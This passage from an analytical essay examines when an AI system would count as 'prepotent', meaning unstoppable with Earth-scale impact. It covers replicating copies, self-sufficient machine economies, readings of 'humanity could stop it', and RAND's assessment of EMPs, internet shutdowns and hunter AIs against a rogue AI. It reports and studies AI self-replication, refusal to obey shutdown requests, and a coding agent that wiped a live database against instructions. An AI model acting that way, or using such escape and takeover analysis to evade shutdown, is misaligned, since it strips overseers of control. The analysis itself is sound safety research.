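or about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run on less of it. A later interview with him for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation and podcast, raises the possible number to tens or hundreds of billions, if the world has enough hardware.

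The arithmetic is correct, but it understates how much the copies could work. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so 317 million copies could work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

The two inputs, the computing needed to train the system and to run each copy, are much less certain. Karnofsky takes them from a report by Ajeya Cotra, but sets the computing needed to run a copy at about a tenth of her central estimate. Substituting her estimate for that figure alone would reduce the number of copies to about 32 million. Karnofsky points out that using all of her central assumptions would give a higher total than his, because training would also take far more computing. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two inputs. If training took a thousandth as much computing as Karnofsky assumes and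 running a copy took the same amount, there would be about 300,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company.

The estimate also gives the number of workers, but not how much they would achieve together. Many copies of one model might repeat each other's mistakes or wait for the same slow experiment. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies cooperate against people, and leaves their motives to other essays. Without that assumption, a company with 300 million digital workers would be very rich and powerful, but people would still control it.

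### How much general intelligence is needed

Karnofsky's copies can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can do from a computer, so they would count as AGI on most definitions. His argument shows that an AI need not be superintelligent to threaten humanity, but it does not show that an AI could do so without general intelligence. Technological autonomy requires even more capability. A machine that outdid all the world's leading scientists, engineers and industry professionals might lack some skills, such as comedy, but it would be misleading to call it narrow.

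Financial Express argues that a machine could improve itself if it were better than people only at AI research, even if it couldn't understand emotions or write poetry. Such a specialist could then build a successor with general intelligence. But under the rule for deciding which machines count as one system, the successor belongs to the same system as the machine that built it. The system would therefore probably include general intelligence by the time it became prepotent, even if nobody had found any in the machine originally released.

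Replication is the best candidate for a narrow route to prepotence, but the comparison with viruses makes it look easier than it is. An immune system can use only the body's own cells and chemicals. People facing a spreading program can repair their software, cut off electricity, change the law or replace equipment. Each kind of response poses a different problem for the replicator, and a program that is good only at breaking into computers may be unable to overcome most of them. A replicator that could keep up with resourceful opponents would need a much wider range of skills, though perhaps still not the full human range.

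In practice, the abilities also tend to appear together. The Claude Opus model that raised more money than professional fundraisers belongs to a family whose success rate at end-to-end replication in separate tests rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

A collection of specialised machines is the most convincing example of a system that could be prepotent without general intelligence. One machine could manage mines, another could design chips and a third could negotiate contracts, giving the collection abilities that no single machine has. Even if the collection as a whole counts as generally intelligent, testing its members one by one would not reveal this. Critch and Krueger were therefore right to leave general intelligence out of the definition of prepotence. But they overstate how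 well their three abilities support this choice, because fast copying, the ability that most clearly does not require general intelligence, gives a system little power over the physical world.

### Keeping the machines running

An AI system that destroyed the economy that powers and repairs its computers could not keep running unless it had first secured another source of power and repairs. If it still needed people for electricity, chips and maintenance, they could stop it by refusing to work, unless it could force or persuade them to continue.

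A system does not have to be self-sufficient from the start if it acts quickly. Let T_run be the time its machines would keep working after people withdrew their labour, and T_change the time it would need either to complete its transformation of the Earth or to take over its own upkeep. Human labour is dispensable if

T_change < T_run.

T_run is the time until the first of the system's essential supplies fails. Chips can last for years, but a power grid needs constant attention, and many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel. A system with its own solar panels and batteries could therefore run much longer than one that relied on a public grid. Eventually it would need new chips, and to make them it would have to control factories, chemical plants and mines.

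The experiments on replication, persuasion and AI research all used equipment that people powered and maintained, so they provide almost no evidence about T_run. Cold Takes describes how machines might overcome this dependence on people. Companies might by then have put AI in charge of large numbers of robots for profit. Machines could also recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, then build factories from a protected base. Karnofsky calls this account speculative, and he gives no estimate for robots comparable to his calculation for copies. Evidence that software reasons well would not establish that robots could repair a power line or run a chip factory unaided.

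Critch and Krueger's strict definition of prepotence supposes that everyone, including the system's human allies, suddenly agrees to stop it. A system that relied on those allies could therefore be very hard to defeat in practice without being prepotent.

### What the three cases could do

The spreading fleet comes closest to having only a narrow ability. Its copies would have to break into computers and keep adapting as defenders responded, but people would still supply their electricity and replacement parts. To be prepotent, the fleet would also have to either change the Earth before those supplies ran out or gain control of enough robots, power stations and factories to maintain itself.

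The machine economy is described as self-sufficient. It could divide the necessary skills among many specialised machines, so no single machine would need general intelligence. Of the three cases, it best fits the claim that a system could be prepotent without AGI.

The obedient state system would probably need something close to general intelligence, either to outdo the rest of the world's scientists or to supply millions of human-level copies. It would not need to be self-sufficient as long as the country's citizens ran its power stations and repaired its machines, but those citizens could stop it by refusing to do that work.

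## Measuring whether the impact matches humanity's

The impact clause, one half of Critch and Krueger's definition, compares an AI system's effects with humanity's transformation of the Earth "thus far", but they give no unit for the comparison. Scientists and economists have published totals for several of the changes people have made, and an AI system might match humanity on one of them while falling far short on another.

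### Weight, land and living things

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated that the solid objects people have made and still use weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of everything alive. This mass had doubled about every 20 years over the previous century, and people were adding about 30 billion tonnes a year. The estimate leaves out waste, exhaust gases, and the rock and soil that people dig up but do not use.

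Most of the total is concrete and gravel. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total to buildings and a third to transport infrastructure. Everything movable, such as vehicles, ships and machinery, comes to about 17 billion tonnes, or 1.6%. Galbraith and colleagues caution that mass isn't necessarily the most relevant measure, since producing a kilogram of gold can do far more environmental damage than producing a kilogram of gravel. Mass is also a poor measure for machines, because much of the total exists to house and transport people, and an industry that needed neither homes nor motorways could transform the planet while weighing much less.

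Measuring impact by weight also understates humanity's early impact. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that human-made things weighed 10 to 100 million tonnes in 2600 BCE, when farming was already thousands of years old. That is at most 0.01% of today's total. By 1900 the figure was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of today's. By this measure, nearly all of humanity's impact came after 1900, and the agricultural revolution hardly counts, even though Critch and Krueger name it in their definition.

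The effects of farming are easier to see in plants. Elhacham and colleagues report that people have roughly halved the mass of plants since the first agricultural revolution, from about two trillion tonnes to one, mainly by clearing and managing forests and changing how they use land. The lost plant mass is about equal to the mass of all human-made things now in use. Livestock farming alone occupies 26% of the land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. But land area doesn't measure how much the land has changed, so a lightly grazed hillside counts as much as a car park of the same size. It also leaves out the oceans.

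*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that people contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. People and livestock together therefore contain about 23 times as much carbon as wild mammals. This dominance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet* puts wild mammals at 60 million.

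The comparison becomes much less certain further back in time. Bar-On and colleagues say pre-human biomass is very difficult to estimate accurately, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes media and campaign groups for largely ignoring this warning.

A measure designed for animals can also leave out machines. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, multiplied the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. Human movement came to about 40 times that of wild birds, land mammals and land arthropods together, and it has grown 40-fold since 1850. Robots have no biomass, so their movement would add nothing to this total even if they covered the planet.

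### Energy and money

Energy is a better measure of machine activity, because every mine, factory and computer needs it, whatever its purpose. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Spread over a year, that is an average power of

6 × 10²⁰ J ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ W,

or 19 terawatts. Galbraith and colleagues, who use a figure of about 20 terawatts, compare it to roughly half the energy that land plants store above ground as new growth.

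Annual energy use does not include the forests people cleared in earlier centuries. It is also a poor measure of actions that need hardly any energy, such as persuading a government to surrender or releasing a disease.

World economic output is the most familiar measure of human activity, but it depends heavily on prices. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output in 2025 was $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. Prices would be an even worse guide to the output of automated firms that produced only for each other. If machines made a product almost free, as in Critch's example of very cheap solar panels, it could add less to measured output even as its effects on the world grew.

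Energy use and economic output have also grown at different rates. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the first edition of the Energy Institute's review, which is now in its 75th edition. A machine industry as large as the human economy of that time would now use a sixth as much energy as humanity but produce only a fourteenth as much output.

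### Changes in politics and culture

None of these totals would change on the day one government took control of the world, or the day elections stopped mattering. Galbraith and colleagues deliberately exclude institutions, corporations and social norms from what they weigh because they want a clear physical definition. This definition is sensible for Earth science, but it leaves out much of what made the industrial revolution important, including where people worked and who held power over them.

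Critch and Krueger's wording leaves open whether political and cultural changes count. The phrase "humanity's habitat" suggests physical surroundings, but they compare effects by how "significant" they are, and a change in who governs can be very significant even if it alters little physically. If a machine industry would match humanity's use of energy and materials, its impact is clearly large enough. If it would fall short, its political or cultural effects might still be large enough, and somebody has to judge those without a unit of measurement.

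### How long a growing industry would take

As an illustration, suppose that a machine industry starts with one million tonnes of equipment, about half the weight of the world's aircraft, and doubles in mass every year. To match all human-made things, the number of doublings it needs is

log₂(1.1 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶) ≈ 20,

so it would take about 20 years. Everything in this example is invented except the masses it is compared with.

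Human-made mass would also grow during that time. If T is the industry's doubling time in years, and human-made mass keeps doubling every 20 years, the industry catches up after about

20 ÷ (1/T − 1/20) years.

| Industry's doubling time | Years to match movable things (17 billion tonnes) | Years to match all human-made mass, fixed at 1.1 trillion tonnes | Years to match it if it keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
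| 3 months | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 year | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 years | 42 | 60 | 71 |

The doubling time matters far more than the choice between these targets. Even starting with an industry a thousand times larger would only cut the number of years needed by about half.

The industry would look small for most of this period. Three doublings before it matched humanity, it would be only an eighth as large. People would then have nine years to respond if it doubled every three years, but nine months if it doubled every three months.

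Steady doubling would be hard to sustain. In the one-year case, the industry would have to add about 550 billion tonnes in its final year, some 18 times what people were adding annually when Elhacham and colleagues made their estimate. That is also more than the roughly 320 billion tonnes of material that machines now move at the Earth's surface each year, according to Galbraith and colleagues. They note that past growth of 3.6% a year does not predict future growth, because the rate depends on labour, technology and resources. An industry that doubled every year would probably run short of energy, ore or transport before it reached a trillion tonnes, so the times in the table are better read as minimums for each doubling time.

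### Which humanity, and up to when

"Thus far" could refer to June 2020, when Critch and Krueger published their definition, to the day a system is deployed, or to the moment its effects are complete. The choice matters because the total keeps rising. At 30 billion tonnes a year, people have added about 180 billion tonnes since 2020, and the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The anthropocene is upon us* projects that the total will exceed two trillion tonnes by 2040.

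The most sensible baseline is humanity's impact on the day of deployment. If the baseline kept rising with human industry, a machine industry that started small and doubled every 20 years would never match it, even if it eventually covered the planet, because human industry would be growing at the same rate. And if people owned the machine industry at first, its factories would count as human-made, so every tonne it added would also raise the baseline it had to match.

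Deciding how much of human history to include in the comparison is harder. Taken literally, the definition covers all of it, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yet Critch and Krueger write that transformative AI, which need only match one such revolution, "roughly corresponds" to the impact clause. Their overview describes prepotent AI more loosely still, as technology that would bring about unstoppable "globally significant changes to the Earth".

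If we use the human-made mass of 1900 to represent the results of the early industrial revolution, the threshold for matching humanity's whole record is about 31 times as high (1,100 ÷ 35). An industry that keeps doubling needs only about five more doublings to grow 31-fold, so the higher threshold makes little difference. In the example with yearly doubling, the industry would pass the lower threshold after about 15 years and the higher one after about 20.

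The difference matters for changes whose impact stops growing between the two thresholds. Suppose a technology permanently reorganised the world's work as thoroughly as steam power did, and then stopped developing. Even if nobody could reverse the change, its impact would be smaller than that of everything humanity has done. The technology would be transformative and unstoppable without being prepotent, although Critch and Krueger treat that combination as equivalent to prepotence. The literal reading is preferable, because otherwise the impact clause would add nothing to the definition of transformative AI. Changes that reach only the lower threshold are still a concern for people who want to prevent irreversible harm.

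### Would human extinction be enough?

Critch and Krueger state that any AI system humanity could not survive is "automatically prepotent". Nobody would be left to reverse such a system's effects. But the system must also satisfy the impact clause, and extinction by itself might change the planet surprisingly little.

If an AI spread a disease that killed everyone and then stopped running, the total mass of living things would fall by only about 0.01%, and roads and buildings would still be standing the next morning. But energy supply would fall almost to nothing and economic output to zero. The trillion tonnes of human-made things would also disappear from the statistics, because Elhacham and colleagues count abandoned buildings as waste, which they exclude. By these measures, extinction would be a change as large as humanity's present activity, but in the opposite direction.

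Whether undoing human activity counts as matching it depends partly on definition. Most people would consider human extinction at least as significant as the invention of farming, and on that view extinction satisfies the clause. Critch and Krueger's use of "automatically" therefore depends on a judgement about what matters, and measuring the Earth cannot settle that judgement.

### Whether the three cases are large enough

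The spreading fleet would not satisfy the impact clause just by occupying computers. Galbraith and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that all the movable equipment for storing, processing and displaying information weighs about a billion tonnes, or roughly a thousandth of human-made mass. Copying software onto it adds no mass. Unless the fleet gained control of heavy industry, it could satisfy the clause only by disrupting the computers people depend on so severely and for so long that the damage was comparable to what humanity has built.

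The machine economy would satisfy the clause if it kept growing. If it took over all of today's movable equipment, it would need about six doublings to reach the present human-made mass. That would take about six years at one doubling a year, or about 120 years at the pace of the past century. An automated economy that stayed small and stable would not qualify, even if it could run without people.

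Whether the obedient state system's impact would match humanity's depends on what its government orders. Building industry on the scale of the machine economy would be enough. If the government used the system only to rule the world, farms and cities might look much the same, and the physical measures would hardly change. Lasting rule over everyone on Earth could reasonably count as an effect on the scale of the two revolutions, but someone who reads "habitat" as purely physical would disagree.

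## Deciding what "humanity could not stop it" means

People may fail to stop a technology because they lack the means, or because they have the means and never agree to use them. Critch and Krueger's unstoppability clause, as worded, counts only a lack of means. If people could stop a technology by acting together, it is not prepotent, even if they are unlikely to do so. Much of the worry about losing control to AI concerns the failure to agree, so how strictly one reads the clause affects whether many of the feared systems count as prepotent.

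### The wording of the clause

Under Critch and Krueger's definition, no "concurrently existing collective of humans" can stop or reverse the effects of a prepotent technology. A collective can be anything from one engineering team to everyone alive, so a technology is stoppable if a single team has a working off switch. In practice, it is enough to test the largest collective, because if everyone agreed, they could do whatever a smaller group could, without opposition. Critch told the Future of Life Institute much the same, saying that if every human in the world decided that the technology should stop, "we would fail".

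The words "concurrently existing" exclude future generations, who might have better tools. They also mean that the answer can change from year to year. Critch and Krueger describe a deployed technology that becomes unsurvivable without changing, because a conflict between humans has destroyed the resources or coordination they needed to control it. A technology could become unstoppable in the same way, or more slowly if people left all their work to machines and grew weaker in mind and body.

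"Ability" is harder to define. *Feasibility* (2016), a working paper on what people can do alone and together, quotes Brennan and Southwood's definition that an action is feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". By this definition, someone who doesn't know a safe's combination is unable to open it, because they would almost certainly fail if they tried, even though they could turn the dial to the right numbers by luck. People who would succeed if they tried have the ability even if they never use it.

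Under the clause, we then suppose that everyone in the collective suddenly agrees "that the transformation should be reversed or stopped". Taken literally, this covers agreement on the goal but not on a plan. Every country could want to end fossil fuel use and still wait for the others to start. If such a deadlock counted as a failure to stop the transformation, assuming agreement would make very little difference, so it is better to assume that people agree on the plan as well.

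But the wording does not guarantee that the agreement lasts. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch imagined an AI socially skilled enough to win elections and broker deals between nations. Whenever people try to coordinate against it, it divides them again with whispers, threats or offers. He counted this AI as prepotent, although everybody wants it to stop. He would be wrong if their agreement were permanent, because they would carry out the shutdown. If the agreement has to survive the AI's interference, he is right as long as the AI can break it up before people finish the shutdown. An hour-long shutdown might therefore succeed even if a ten-year one would fail.

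Finally, people can alter a change without stopping it. Critch and Krueger don't say how far people must reduce a change to stop it, but the impact clause suggests a limit. Suppose a machine industry would otherwise grow until its impact was ten times humanity's. If people held it to twice humanity's impact, they would only have altered the change. Holding it to a tenth would count as stopping it for the purposes of the definition, because the remaining impact would be too small to satisfy the impact clause.

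### Lacking the means or lacking the agreement

Under the unanimity reading, which follows the original wording, an AI system is unstoppable only if people would fail to stop it even if everyone agreed to do so. Under the looser feasible-coordination reading, it is unstoppable if no effort that real institutions could organise would stop it.

Anything unstoppable on the unanimity reading is also unstoppable on the feasible-coordination reading, because a united humanity could make every effort that real institutions could organise. The use of fossil fuels shows that the converse does not hold. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people could still stop climate change, because they would succeed if every human agreed now to stop, though he was not predicting that they would. If governments could not negotiate and enforce any treaty that would end the use of fossil fuels, then that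 use is unstoppable on the feasible-coordination reading but not on the unanimity reading.

Institutions sometimes succeed in stopping a harmful technology. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the CFCs that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. CFC production was therefore stoppable on both readings. But if a technology could transform the Earth in five years, a treaty that took 14 years would come too late.

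The feasible-coordination reading needs an assumption about who is trying to stop the technology. A fair test is to suppose that the major governments have decided to stop it while everyone else keeps their present interests and opinions. Without such an assumption, every popular technology would oddly count as unstoppable. No institution today could organise the abolition of electricity, for example, mainly because hardly anyone wants to abolish it.

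*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains a test that may lie between the two readings. It counts a change in society as practically irreversible if nobody can reverse it given "the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group". If this means actual groups, other people may resist a group's attempt to reverse the change. Suppose a united humanity could reverse a change, but no minority could do so against the majority's opposition. On that reading, the change would be practically irreversible but not unstoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense.

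Policy definitions don't assume that everyone agrees either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two that came out of wide consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that AI operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one case, a coding system wiped a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues think this could count as loss of control under the European code, but not under the report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

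Stix and colleagues list coordination failures, along with missing knowledge and resources, among the obstacles to interrupting harm. They chart twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Because persistence was difficult to estimate, they used the same figure for economic damage on both axes. The chart therefore cannot show an enormous change that people could easily stop, or a modest one that they could not.

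### What each reading leaves out

The unanimity reading leaves out disasters that people could have stopped together but did not. In one version of the Production Web from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. The governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so they do nothing. The obstacle is partly disagreement, since those people would not fight a shutdown they agreed to. The economy could thus become unstoppable in practice well before the point in the story when even a united humanity would fail to stop it. An observer using only the unanimity reading would give no warning during that time.

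The feasible-coordination reading includes such cases, but leaves out disasters that institutions could have prevented but neglected. It also does not distinguish a powerful machine from a weak government. On this reading, a country could make a technology unstoppable by abolishing its regulator, even if the technology stayed the same.

Work on collective action gives some reason to doubt that "humanity could stop it" describes a real ability. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The feasibility of collectives' actions*, argues that a group can be blameworthy for failing to meet its obligations, which suggests that unused abilities matter. But Lawford-Smith points out elsewhere that groups such as humanity as a whole, to which philosophers assign duties, lack features that collectives have. *Feasibility* argues that some things people seem able to do together are not feasible. These doubts count against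 blaming humanity for not acting as one. They are less damaging to the unanimity reading, which assumes agreement only to separate the AI system's strength from disagreements among the people facing it.

It seems best to keep the unanimity reading as the meaning of "prepotent" and to report separately whether the technology is unstoppable on the feasible-coordination reading. If a technology is unstoppable only because people can't coordinate well enough, treaties and stronger institutions could still help after its deployment. If even a united humanity could not stop it, people have to act before the technology reaches that point.

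### A more exact version

Neither reading specifies how much people may sacrifice, how long they have, or how likely they must be to succeed. Critch and Krueger give no formula, so the following one is an addition to their definition and not part of it. AI is unstoppable at time t if, for every plan x in a permitted set P that costs at most k,

Pr(people halt or reverse the impact by t + D | they try x from time t) < p.

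The formula means that every permitted plan within the cost limit k has a probability below p of halting or reversing the impact within the period D. This is the probability of success if people try the plan, as in Brennan and Southwood's definition. According to *Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use a yes-or-no test for what is feasible and a scale for how feasible it is. The formula can provide both. The highest probability of success among permitted plans within the cost limit measures how stoppable the AI is, and the AI counts as unstoppable if that probability is below p.

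The set P of permitted plans determines who takes part. On the unanimity reading, it contains every plan that all living people could attempt together, and on the feasible-coordination reading, only those that real institutions could organise. P should also include only plans that people could follow with what they know at time t. For example, if nobody knows which computers hold the copies, P can include "search for the copies and switch off any that turn up" but not "switch off these 412 computers at noon". The search plan's chance of success depends on how good the search is.

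Humanity's defences include AI systems that do what their operators want. The probability that humanity could stop a hostile system then has to allow for the defending AI failing, which is a serious possibility if it is a copy of the model it is supposed to fight. A plan should not count if it leaves people facing a second system they can't stop.

The hardest setting to choose is the limit on how much harm stopping the machine may do. With no limit, a machine would count as stoppable even if people could stop it only by destroying every power station, and billions of them then died of cold and hunger. Few people would call such a machine stoppable. A rule that excludes any plan more harmful than the machine itself fails for harmless machines, because even pressing an off switch would do more harm than leaving the machine running. The rule would exclude the off switch and make the machine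 count as unstoppable. A fixed limit on deaths avoids this problem, and analysts can give verdicts for several limits.

The time allowed for stopping the AI, D, should be shorter than the time the AI needs to complete its transformation, unless people could undo the change afterwards. If the required probability of success, p, were 0.001, people would count as able to stop a system even if their best attempt had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. A high value such as 0.9 is more cautious, because it classes a system as unstoppable unless people would have at least a 90% chance of stopping it.

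This example, with invented numbers, shows how much these settings matter. A group of automated factories still buys some electricity and spare parts from people, who have four possible plans.

| Plan | Who must take part | Deaths | Chance of success within 1 year | Chance of success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and court orders | A few governments | None | 2% | 10% |
| Trade embargo | Most governments | 1 million | 10% | 70% |
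| Total boycott and power cut | Everyone | 20 million | 80% | 90% |
| Bombing every power station | A few governments | 2 billion | 95% | 95% |

Suppose p is 50%, the limit is 100 million deaths, and people have one year. On the unanimity reading they could stop the factories, because the boycott has an 80% chance of success. On the feasible-coordination reading they could not, because the boycott requires everyone to take part and the best remaining plan, the embargo, has only a 10% chance. If governments had ten years, the embargo would have a 70% chance, and the factories would be stoppable on both readings. Removing the limit on deaths would also make them stoppable on both readings, even within a year, because bombing would then be allowed. But if p were 90%, with the original limit and a single year, the factories would be unstoppable on both readings. The factories are the same in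 every case, so anyone who calls a system unstoppable should state the reading, p, death limit and time frame they used.

### An AI that nobody wants to stop

Suppose an AI persuades everyone never to object to it, but leaves a working off switch in a room anyone can enter. On the unanimity reading, the AI is stoppable, because if everyone suddenly agreed to stop it, somebody would press the switch before the AI could change their minds again.

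*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, the persuaded people have already lost some control, because they can no longer set the goal of stopping the AI. Under the unanimity reading, we assume people have that goal and check only whether they could achieve it, so we cannot detect this kind of loss.

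On the unanimity reading, the AI becomes unstoppable once people give up the means of stopping it, which could be years after it persuaded them. They might remove the switch, hand over their power stations and weapons, or let the last engineers who understood the system retire without training successors. On the feasible-coordination reading, the AI might be unstoppable as soon as it has persuaded people. Even if a few governments decided to act, they would need the help of police officers, engineers and voters, who would refuse.

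A switch that nobody is currently willing to press can still make people safer, because opinions can change back. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, much of the effect of a single conversation faded within months. People can act on second thoughts only if they have not dismantled the switch.

### An AI that stops when asked

An AI that reliably stops when people ask it to is not prepotent, however capable it is, because asking is an easy plan that works. Critch's solar-panel robot is similarly stoppable because it gives up when nobody answers the door. Two copies of a model could have the same knowledge and skills, yet only one might be prepotent if further training had made it refuse to stop. Prepotence depends on a system's disposition as well as its power, so testing only its abilities cannot establish it.

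How much the disposition matters depends on what people could do if the AI refused. Critch and Krueger distinguish instruction, which means telling a system what to do, from control, which includes shutting it down or dismantling it when instructions no longer work. Let q be the probability that the AI obeys a request to stop, and r the probability that people could force it to stop after it had refused. Their chance of stopping it is then

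q + (1 − q)r.

A weak AI has an r close to 1, so its obedience hardly matters, but r may be close to 0 for an extremely powerful AI, so people would have to rely almost entirely on q. If q is 0.99 and r is 0, the AI counts as stoppable for any p up to 0.99, even though there is a 1% chance that nobody could stop it.

A request to stop the AI also has to end the change to the Earth. Suppose the AI has built successors that ignore such requests. If they would continue the change, they belong to the same system under the rule for deciding which machines count as one system. The original machine might then switch itself off when asked while the rest of the system continued the change.

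An obedient AI can also become prepotent without gaining any new ability. Its owner could order it to ignore all future requests to stop, including the owner's. If it complied and was strong enough to resist everyone, giving that order would be a prepotent AI deployment event.

### An AI that people can steer but not halt

Suppose people cannot stop an automated economy from covering much of the planet with factories, but can decide where the factories go and which pollutants they release. The economy is still prepotent, because altering the change does not count as stopping it.

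The internet is a much milder case. Nobody owns it, and Critch and Krueger note that it is not easy to shut down by legitimate means, although governments and companies constantly change what people can do on it. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control of something minor at one level and keep control of what matters more at a higher level. In the automated economy, people lose control at the higher level, because they still choose the form of the change but not whether it happens.

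People who have enough control over a system's direction can also stop it. If they could steer the economy into any form they liked, they could choose one too small to satisfy the impact clause, which requires changing the Earth at least as much as humanity has. A system is therefore steerable but unstoppable only if every outcome people could steer it towards would still satisfy that clause.

For the people affected, the choice among those outcomes could matter more than whether the system is prepotent. They might be better off with an unstoppable economy that they could steer away from poisoning the air than with one that people could stop but never would.

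### Whether people could stop the three cases

On the unanimity reading, where everyone cooperates, people can stop the spreading fleet as long as they still supply its electricity and repairs and can themselves go without both for long enough. If cutting the power everywhere would do too much harm to be allowed, stopping the fleet depends on whether they could find and remove the copies in a less destructive way. The fleet is more likely to be unstoppable on the feasible-coordination reading, which assumes only as much cooperation as people could realistically achieve, because one country that refused to help could give it a refuge.

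The machine economy would no longer stop if people refused to work for it. A united humanity might still be able to destroy its mines and factories, unless they were strongly defended. Critch suggested to the Future of Life Institute that self-sustaining factories might aim nuclear weapons at people trying to stop them. If people could win only by accepting billions of deaths, the machine economy would be unstoppable under any limit on acceptable deaths that ruled out such a plan. If we count only the coordination that people could feasibly achieve, it could become unstoppable much earlier, while many people still depended on it and would defend it.

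The obedient state system is not prepotent on the unanimity reading, because "everyone" includes the officials it obeys, who could order it to stop. On the feasible-coordination reading, the answer depends on whether anyone could persuade, replace or defeat a government that refused to give that order. If the system were powerful enough, the rest of humanity might be unable to do any of these.

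## What the available means of stopping a distributed AI could achieve

An AI with copies on computers all over the world would be among the hardest to stop, because people would have to act in many places at once. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, assessed three drastic ways to fight such an AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered only options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He also assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. No present AI can maintain its own hardware, so his conclusions apply to an AI much harder to stop than today's.

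### Options for a single country

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space can induce high voltages in wires on the ground and destroy the electronics attached to them. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, but buildings weaken it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may have similar protection. According to Vermeer, the only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a pulse.

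Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, the United States would need about

0.1 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

The pulses would also damage the power grids and communications that people need to survive and keep fighting. The AI might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and strike back. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be viable. If people know where an AI is running, cutting the power to that data centre or region would do less damage.

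Shutting down the global internet would be an attempt to keep the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Most sites would become unreachable if nearly all of these companies did so at once, but most of them are probably outside the United States.
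- The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without those servers, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- People could disconnect the physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some.

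A shutdown would also interrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and much of industry. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, although they are highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. A hunter might need so much independence to beat its target that people could not control it either. But its operators could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had only the computing power it could steal.

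These tools would do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, unless people lost control of them. Vermeer suggests combining several methods but warns that even this might fail. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

Vermeer's verdict is limited in scope because several of the obstacles are other countries. If everyone agreed to stop the AI, the backbone companies would withdraw their routes voluntarily, and power station staff could cut off the electricity without anyone needing nuclear warheads. The remaining obstacles would be technical, since the AI might find other routes for its messages, generate its own power or hide. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, though he calls them "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. A united humanity could take thousands of these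 measures at once.

### How officials responded in an exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) asked what the American government would do about such an AI. They ran a two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times within two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Vermeer is one of the co-authors, so his paper and this exercise are not independent evidence.

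The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. One week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

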